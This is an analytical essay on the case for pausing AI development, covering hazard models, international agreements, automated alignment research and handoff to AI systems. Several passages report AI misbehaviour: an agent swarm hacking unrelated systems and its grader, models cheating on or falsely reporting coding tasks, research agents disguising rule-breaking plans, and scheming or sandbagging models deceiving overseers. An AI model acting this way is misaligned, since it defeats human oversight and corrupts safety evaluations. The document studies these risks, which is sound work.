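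Part of this disagreement comes from an assumption. The basic scenario holds the yield constant, so smarter AI systems are no better at safety research, and it lets everything that researchers learn from a weak model apply fully to a strong one. Gan relaxes both for a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the freed computing power:

- If the yield triples over the takeoff period, it is still best to pause immediately.
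- If half of early knowledge has stopped being useful by the end, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain from the delay.
- If both are true, the best start is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe falls to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

Within this range, getting the timing wrong adds about 3 points to the risk, while not pausing adds more than 40. Losing knowledge raises the risk more than bad timing does. With a constant yield, an immediate pause cuts the risk by 60 points if all the knowledge carries over and by 44 if half of it does. But the range may be too narrow. Someone who expects AI systems to make alignment research twenty times as productive, rather than three times, has a much stronger reason to wait for them.

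### When two countries pause

An agreement has to cover at least two developers, and Gan extends the model to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Each country's AI models can cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. During a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, while their stocks of chips keep growing.

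| Arrangement | Takeoff of 18 months at full speed | Takeoff of 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Mutual pause of 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Mutual pause of 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

For the faster takeoff, Gan also reports results for a 12-month pause. The chance of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does, so an agreement reduces the risk very little in the first year. Its benefit is that the pause can continue into a second and third year, because a leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months loses its lead. A country with a smaller lead would need an agreement sooner.

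These are the most encouraging numbers in the literature on pauses, but they depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that the countries comply, although in Gan's main example the agreement is sustainable for only about 19 months. The second is that all danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone from the other country's. If the other country's takeoff continues and stays dangerous, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 6.7%. Racing gives 99% in that case, so the two years of research remove about a fifth of the risk rather than most of it.

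The follower's slower safety research also explains much of the remaining risk in the slow-takeoff column. Of the 10.3% risk left after a 36-month pause, 8.9 percentage points come from the follower. If the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the total drops to 1.5%. Under a fast takeoff, where less risk remains, the same commitment lowers it from 2.3% to 1.6%. A country that keeps its alignment results to itself leaves its rival's systems more dangerous, and in this model everyone bears the consequences, including that country.

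### Making promises before anyone knows the yield

Governments would have to write the rules of a pause without knowing which column of the yield table applies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines what a regulator can guarantee under that uncertainty. The regulator promises that monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay would let a rival overtake. These guarantees have to hold at every yield the regulator cannot rule out, so whether it can make both depends on the lowest of those yields.

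The ceiling on state hazard in the example is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the yield from the earlier sections, with every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay. If the true yield is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed value, no rule can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay, even if all 30 months go to safety research.

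That calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI, so a workable plan needs a somewhat higher yield. Gan's plan has the lab spend 12 months on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, capability research needs only an eighth of it at the restart instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This keeps both promises as long as the yield is at least 69% of the assumed value. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service until month 30. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work if the yield is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value.

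This standard is strict because a regulator who believes there is a 30% chance that research achieves nothing cannot guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard, however likely success is. For someone deciding whether a pause is worth having, it is more informative to weight the cases by their probability, as in the calculation that gave 51% for a 12-month pause. The guarantee is more relevant to a government that has to tell its citizens, or a rival, what the rules will achieve.

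Uncertainty about the yield also affects which kind of rule to choose. A pause of fixed length ends on a known date, but the risk that remains depends on how well the research went. A ceiling on hazard makes development wait until the research has gone well enough, so the length of the delay is uncertain. One of Gan's comparisons sets the full-speed risk at 75% for every yield. In that comparison, at a quarter of the assumed yield, the ceiling delays development by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 points, because a modest hazard that lasts for years adds up to more than a high one that lasts for weeks. At the same yield, a 12-month pause that puts the freed computing power into safety research lowers the risk by about 20 points.

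Gan's estimates suggest that better evidence about yields would let a regulator withhold fewer services and shorten the learning phase. To keep the two promises, a regulator who can rule out only yields below 69% of the assumed value must withhold about 13% of the services that customers would have received over five years. One who can rule out all yields below the assumed value can keep the same promises while withholding 4.1%, with a learning phase of seven and a half months instead of twelve.

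## Whether alignment research can advance without stronger AI models

Gan's calculations assume that safety research continues at its usual pace while models stop improving. Some critics of a pause reject that assumption. They think alignment research advances largely because models improve, so a developer that stops building stronger models also stops learning how to align them. If they are right, a long pause would do little for alignment, and letting models keep improving slowly would be better.

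### What researchers need strong models for

Alignment researchers study AI models and use them as tools, and some failures may appear only above a certain level of capability. A pause in developing stronger models would set back alignment research differently in each case.

Researchers studying a model typically change how it is trained, watch what it does and try again. A pause would limit this work to existing models, so how much it would slow progress depends on how much is left to learn from them. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compares slowing down to align them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers would have real failures to investigate during a pause now. In the incident that helped change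 Amodei's mind about speed, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

Models also write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, and a pause would deny researchers better assistants than they have now. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, writing when they expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year at the time. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the plan as a hope that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If that is the main hope, a pause would give such systems more time to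 work if it came after they arrived, but would only delay their work if it came before.

Researchers find it hardest to do without stronger models when a failure requires abilities that existing models lack. A model must be able to recognise a test to behave well only during tests, so researchers can learn little about this failure from a model that cannot. They can train a weak model to imitate a failure they expect, but not one that nobody has thought of. Suppose failures of this kind account for a fifth of the hazard of 1.386 in Gan's full-speed scenario. Even if a long pause eliminated all the rest, a hazard of 0.2 × 1.386 ≈ 0.28 would remain, giving a 24% chance of catastrophe.

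Nobody knows whether the right share is a fifth, and people who have thought hard about it disagree. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed a related question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). One of their main disagreements was over how well far more capable AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there can be no decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. A pause can't provide that evidence, but building the systems to get it means discovering the failures in models that may be powerful enough to do serious harm.

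### Belrose's case against a pause

The argument that alignment research needs stronger models played a large part in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, lists Nora Belrose among those who opposed any pause. Belrose started from the premise that hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time. Engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would have limited alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

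Belrose also argued that alignment and capability work are almost inseparable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers made it better behaved and much more useful. A ban on capability research might therefore cover a lot of alignment research. Belrose predicted that safety projects would need government approval in case they advanced capabilities, and that this would slow them the way drug regulation slows medicine.

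Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had left the field with misleading ideas, and expected a pause to bring back similar conditions. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of Belrose's examples, got some things right and described something like the direction that alignment research later took. According to Astral Codex Ten, the book contains some useful theory, but its practical speculations mostly seem outdated.

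Alignment work adds to capability if its methods make models more useful, but this kind of inseparability doesn't imply that models have to become more capable before alignment work can continue. The overlap is mainly a problem for the people drafting an agreement, who have to decide whether researchers may retrain existing models and how much more capable the retrained models may be.

The years before GPT-3 are also a poor guide to a pause. Few people worked on alignment then, so their progress is weak evidence of what a large, well-funded effort could do, even in pure theory. They also lacked strong models, whereas researchers during a pause would have every model built so far. Belrose's view that there was little left to align is harder to hold after this year's incidents than it was in 2023. Some participants doubted it even then, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, who suggested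 that training a model to say nice things to the people in charge of it might only hide different goals.

Supporters of a pause can also reply that it is reversible. If research stalls for lack of stronger models, the parties can allow models one step more capable, then pause again and study them. This would preserve the cycle of trial and correction that Belrose values, though at a slower pace.

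The reply works only if development can restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget a technology as good as its supporters say. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that rapid progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart once it lost momentum, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips. Neither argument draws on evidence from an actual AI pause, and whether development could restart probably depends on how the pause treats companies. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pausing alone should move its capability researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resume training if nobody follows. That would keep the staff and some of the revenue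 needed for a restart, and put more people on alignment in the meantime.

### What Amodei expects from a slowdown

In 2023, advocates of a pause had trouble saying what researchers would do with the extra time. Amodei now says they could study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment.

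The September essay proposes three steps towards this. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would stop training. The urgency comes partly from the OpenAI incident. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

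If existing models really give researchers plenty to study without stronger ones, that supports a pause at least as well as a slowdown. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely, and they don't include a shortage of things to study.

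Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that a year or two is not enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. Only an international agreement is likely to provide that much time. The two positions on research differ less than they seem to, because the risk could fall greatly and still be high.

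### More time with each generation of models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat alignment research's dependence on frontier models as one of the arguments for racing to AGI. If slowing model development also slows alignment research, racing reduces safety less than it seems to.

They answer in part that better models don't speed up everything that safety requires. Preventing a war between rivals, or keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, takes political agreement, and legislatures need time to deliberate. Much safety research is also useful only to a developer that can stop making its models more capable. For example, methods for safely using models that may be misaligned work only up to a certain level of capability, so someone has to be able to keep models below that level.

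They also have an answer that works even if alignment research depends heavily on strong models. Suppose a race makes development twice as fast. Each generation of models is then the best available for half as long, and researchers have half as long to study it and work with it. Let y(F) be the amount of safety research done per year with models of capability F, and let v be the speed at which capability rises. The research done on the way to a given capability is

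∫ (y(F) / v) dF.

Halving v doubles this total, however y varies with F. The dependence argument implies that y rises with F, perhaps steeply, but that is not a reason to go fast. A race also draws people and computing power away from safety, which lowers y.

The shape of y does affect the choice between a slowdown and a pause. In a hypothetical example, development has three stages that normally last a year each. Safety research produces 1 unit a year in stage 1, 3 in stage 2 and 10 in stage 3, when models are most useful and most dangerous. The table compares three ways of adding three years.

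| Plan | Research done before stage 3 | Research done by the end of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No added time | 4 | 14 |
| Three-year pause in stage 1 | 7 | 17 |
| Half speed throughout | 8 | 28 |
| Three-year pause in stage 3 | 4 | 44 |

The late pause produces by far the most research, but the developer enters stage 3, the dangerous stage, knowing no more than it would have without an agreement, and then spends four years there instead of one. The early pause is safer while it lasts but produces little research. On these invented numbers, half speed gives the best preparation for stage 3 and produces much research during it, though the developer spends two years there. If research were equally productive in every stage, all three plans would produce the same total, and the early pause would have the advantage of adding its years while models are least dangerous.

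### Ten times the researchers or ten times the years

A developer that doesn't want to slow down might try hiring more alignment researchers instead. This works for parallel research, which people can divide among themselves, such as testing a hundred training methods, but works badly for serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some ideas need years of one person's thought. One reason Larsen and colleagues give for valuing extra time is that serial work might be the bottleneck.

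Suppose that solving alignment takes 100 researcher-years. Of these, 92 go to experiments that anyone can do in any order. The other 8 go to four ideas, each of which takes one person two years and builds on the one before.

Ten researchers can finish in ten years. One works through the ideas in eight years while the other nine complete 72 researcher-years of experiments. All ten then complete the remaining 20 researcher-years in two years.

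With 100 researchers, the experiments take less than a year, but the chain of ideas still takes eight, so ten times the staff saves two years. If an agreement ended after one year, the large team would have used the same 100 researcher-years as the small team did in ten years, but many of its members would have been idle or duplicating experiments, and the team would be halfway through the first idea.

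More people help with the chain if progress depends on luck. Suppose each step takes 18 months of study that nobody can skip, followed by a search that lasts another six months on average and is as likely to end in one week as in any other. Ten people who study the problem separately and then search independently would on average cut the search to about 18 days, because only the fastest has to succeed. The four steps would then take about 6.2 years instead of 8. If the whole two years were a search of this kind, ten people would need only a tenth of the time. So the case for serial time depends on how much of the work is slow understanding, which nobody has measured. (AI systems that think faster than people could also shorten the understanding itself.)

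Differences in talent are another reason to prefer more years to more researchers. Larsen and colleagues think the best alignment researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If a team has one member worth 50 median researchers and nine median members, it produces as much each year as 59 median researchers. Hiring another 90 median researchers raises that to 149, about 2.5 times the output for ten times the staff. Giving the original team ten times as many years would multiply its total output by ten, because its best member would also work ten times as long. The advantage of more time is smaller if some of the new hires are exceptional too.

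Serial research may also be slowed least by a pause. Someone working for years on a theory of how goals form in AI systems might benefit from stronger models, but can start without them. If solving alignment depends on an idea of this kind, time matters more than capability. The extra time would help less if the solution requires a long series of observations of strong models, because researchers wouldn't have those models during a pause.

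### Choosing the moment

The open letter that prompted the 2023 debate asked for a six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend it. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway, and critics warned of an overhang when the pause ended.

Alexander describes a more careful version, the surgical pause. It would start just before someone builds dangerous AI, when the models are most useful to researchers, and last nearly as long as the leader's head start. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. An agreement that binds both sides would allow a longer pause, but they would still have to decide when to start it, and Alexander admits that developers may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI.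 Supporters of a surgical pause recommend being very conservative about this, which in practice means stopping earlier and having weaker models to study.

Another proposal is to slow down when AI systems become able to do essentially all the work of AI research. Such systems would be useful as researchers, and they would resemble the next generation more closely than current models do, so results from studying them should carry over better. Without a slowdown, this stage could be very short, because the systems would be building their successors. Suppose it would last four months with 5% of the research effort going to safety, and an agreement extends it to two years with 50%. Six times as long with ten times the share of effort would allow sixty times as much safety work, before accounting for diminishing returns. Researchers would also have time to find out where delegating work to AI goes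 wrong before they depended on it completely.

Larsen and colleagues also value time at the end because there will probably be more alignment researchers by then, and they will know what kind of system they have to align. A general slowdown that begins years earlier also adds a year, but researchers may not have good AI assistants or that knowledge when they get it.

Current commitments would delay AI progress by much less than two years. Lifland estimates the effect of waiting periods like the one Anthropic has adopted. A period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would cause a median delay of about two months for AI that fully automates AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's 14-day period, if maintained throughout takeoff, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying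 the training of a new model by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. None of these delays is long enough for even a quarter of one two-year step in the chain of ideas in the example above.

Pausing late is also risky, because governments might miss the right time or find that the systems they had waited for were already too dangerous to study safely. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, even though it thinks smarter AI can help with safety research. Lifland argues that an early pause would give time to negotiate with China and signal that the United States is serious. Neither reason depends on how productive the first months of research would be.

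The closer the important systems are, the less an early pause would give up. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. If it happens then, a pause today would be almost the same as a surgical pause, and researchers would lose little. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. If full automation comes that late, a pause today might leave researchers studying models more than a decade behind the ones that matter.

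They disagree mostly about whether AI systems can keep improving AI research many times over with roughly the same chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that they can. Both still think the danger is large enough to need a workable plan now, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty will be necessary. Even governments that favour a late pause would have to start negotiating well before they wanted to pause.

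## Using AI systems to do the alignment research during a slowdown

A pause that starts late gives researchers more capable AI systems to work with, and those systems might be able to do most of the alignment research themselves. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is built around this possibility. The project recommends the scenario but does not predict it. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use much of the added time to have AI systems work out how to align their successors. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the scenario's authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

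### How Plan A uses the time

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect the data centres that hold them. After an initial stop to new training runs, the two countries agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together. Companies still build models and sell access to them, but they have to publish their training methods. This spreads safety findings and gives companies less reason to race for secret methods.

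In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI systems are about as capable as top human experts. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the choice of level in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Expert-level systems are similar enough to current ones that today's imperfect alignment techniques may still more or less work on them. If the techniques fail, people should be able to contain and monitor these systems, which they could not do with a superintelligence.

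The late pause also answers a common objection. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, safe by pausing AI in 2023. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan is to scale quickly to expert-level systems and pause only then (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). Under the plan, people keep using existing systems during the pause, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

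These systems work on alignment for about five years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. Such a workforce would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking per calendar year, and it would finish the eight-year chain of ideas in the earlier example in about a month. Experiments would not speed up as much, since the length of a training run depends on the chips.

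Kokotajlo doubts a few months would be enough even with this help. Developers will probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. They may also face failures they cannot see, because a capable misaligned system could hide its aims until it no longer had to.

Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy. The AI systems start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story. Aligning a superintelligence is harder than aligning an expert-level system, and Alexander thinks people should give the AI systems until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of it. The pause before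 the handover can also last longer if alignment remains unsolved, although the authors worry that the deal would not survive a very long pause.

Kokotajlo thinks a well-executed Plan A would probably solve alignment, though he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. Nobody has adopted the plan, and he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

### Handoff and its conditions

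Plan A ends with a handoff to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full handoff, in which the AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People would no longer have a reliable way to stop these systems if they turned out to seek power for themselves.

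A handoff can also be partial. For example, if AI systems were trustworthy at everything except strategy, humans could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of systems was ready to make them.

Redwood Research sets demanding conditions for a full handoff:

- The AI systems are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own.
- They try to do what people want even on long, open-ended tasks where nobody can check the result.
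- They are good at the work that matters for safety. They can foresee problems, make sound decisions without quick feedback and judge how sure they should be.
- They let the people in charge correct them, and they build successors that do the same.

It recommends handing the research to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and systems no smarter than top experts might still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

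The first systems would not have to be perfect if they were good enough to make the next generation more trustworthy than themselves, and that generation did the same. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose there are 20 generations between expert-level AI and a mature superintelligence, and the first has a 2% chance of building a misaligned successor without noticing. If that chance halves with each generation, the probability that all 20 successors are aligned is 96%. If it stays at 2%, the probability is 67%. If alignment gets harder faster than the AI systems get better at it, so that the chance grows by a tenth each generation, the probability is about 30%.

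Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not confident about how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the remaining risks above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. On this view, most of the difficulty comes before the handoff, when people have to produce the first trustworthy generation of AI systems and recognise that it is trustworthy.

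Keeping later generations of AI systems trustworthy could also take a lot of work. The effort might be negligible compared with what developers put into capabilities, or it might be ten times as much. A developer in a close race could not do that much safety work without falling behind, but it could under an agreement that holds its rivals to the same ceiling.

### Trusting the researchers before their research is done

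People would rely on AI systems to find out whether AI systems can be trusted. If the systems doing the research are misaligned, they might produce false reassurance about themselves or their successors, and showing that they are aligned itself requires alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a chain in which Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The evidence that Agent 0 is not scheming would have to come from outside the chain.

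Under Plan A, people do not trust Agent 0 at first. They contain and monitor the expert-level systems as if these might be hostile, and AI systems from other companies and countries check their work. People first use the systems for research whose results people can check. This early research aims only to produce expert-level systems that do alignment research honestly instead of faking it. People let the systems work on alignment on a huge scale only once they are satisfied that the systems do this, and they hand over only once that research has succeeded.

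This avoids the circularity if work that people can check is enough to reach the first goal. The plan also needs AI systems that are capable enough to do the research and weak enough to contain. Sceptics doubt that such systems can exist. They argue that an AI able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to use, because working out how to align a superintelligence requires understanding how minds form goals and how a system might deceive its overseers. The AI could use the same knowledge to deceive its own overseers.

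Supporters can answer that difficult science has never required anyone smarter than the best human scientists, so enough AI systems at that level should be able to solve alignment given enough time. This is reasonable as an argument about individual ability, but people would have to contain all the systems together, and a billion experts who think 100 times as fast as their guards are harder to contain than one. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be capable enough to do the research and still be weak enough for people to contain safely.

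In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares writes that humans and AI systems working together on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers, a problem that containment wouldn't solve. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Still, he sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down.

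### Mistakes without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming that any AI system is hostile. They are concerned with research that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside sabotage, as well as research that everyone knows has failed, since people could then decline to build the next system.

Some researchers distinguish between crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are crisp tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture even though they would struggle to define one. Supervision is difficult when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed. In alignment research, such tasks include deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model, and combining many uncertain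 results into one estimate of risk.

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Scientists usually correct such errors by testing the idea and finding that it fails. In alignment, developers could release a dangerous system before any decisive test shows that their safety assessment was overconfident.

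AI systems might make errors that are harder to catch. Developers train them partly on human approval, which rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, one might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

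Even a large body of correct papers can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose you think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report one test of it. A safe model would pass every test, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each one. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and it would stay at about 9% if the model passed ten more tests that relied on the same theory.

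AI researchers would help in large part by doing more work, but more work of the same kind does not correct an assumption they all share. It would also be too much for people to review. If AI systems did 100 billion researcher-years of work annually, each of 100,000 human reviewers would have to check a million researcher-years of work every year. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results, then scoring that system on how well another can use those results to predict the original conclusions. Human reviewers would have less to read, but the score would not show whether the original conclusions were right.

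### What AI researchers have achieved so far

AI systems do well at reducing alignment failures that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results.

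The agents tried to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a score from 60% to 70% therefore counts as a quarter of the possible improvement. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

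For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

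Another of their experiments resembles one step in the chain from Agent 0 to superintelligence. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the result is little evidence about failures the audit does not cover.

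The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluations.

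This is strong evidence that AI systems can do the first, checkable stage of Plan A's research, but weaker evidence that they can do the rest. The agents mostly refined methods from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used variations on one known approach. They also had benchmarks to aim at, and nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. They got results within an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. An agreement that caps capabilities would let alignment catch up.

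The researchers also tried to get the agents to produce more original ideas. Two further agents, working on sycophancy and power seeking, could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty, up from 39 and 42, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks, the novel methods did at least as well as the others. In an automated audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All of these problems had a score to aim at, so the results are weak evidence that AI systems could find the kind of new idea that aligning a superintelligence might need.

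Researchers also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers felt confident in the comparison. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

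Someone guessing by coin flip 92 times would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tries, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The gap between the model and humans would add up over many decisions. If a research manager chose among eight proposals in a three-round knockout, with the same chance of a right choice in each round, the best proposal would win 46% of the time at human accuracy and 22% of the time at the model's, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

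Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this benchmark despite being at the frontier on general ones. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would have worked, so a model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score if they share a mistaken view of the field.

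These studies provide little evidence about what a scheming model would do. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that such a model could undermine alignment research, for example by holding back on work it can do. A developer that compared a model's safety research only with the same model's earlier safety research could mistake reduced effort for a hard problem, because nobody knows how much progress a willing model would have made on an original research question.

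### The contrast with mathematics

AI systems have advanced much further in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

Mathematicians can confirm such results with a proof checker, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. They don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid step even if the AI were dishonest or its argument were too strange for any human to follow. They do have to make sure that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. So mathematics largely avoids the circularity of automated alignment research.

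Some parts of alignment research have a check of this kind, or something close to it.

| Task | What can confirm the result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about an AI system | A proof checker | Whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real systems |
| Writing code for an experiment | Running and testing it | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| Reducing a known failure | Benchmarks and audits that the researcher has not seen | Whether the improvement lasts in real use and after further training |
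| Finding sabotage that testers have hidden in research | The testers' own records | Whether real sabotage would look similar |
| Choosing what to study | Expert opinion, and results years later | Whether the experts are right |
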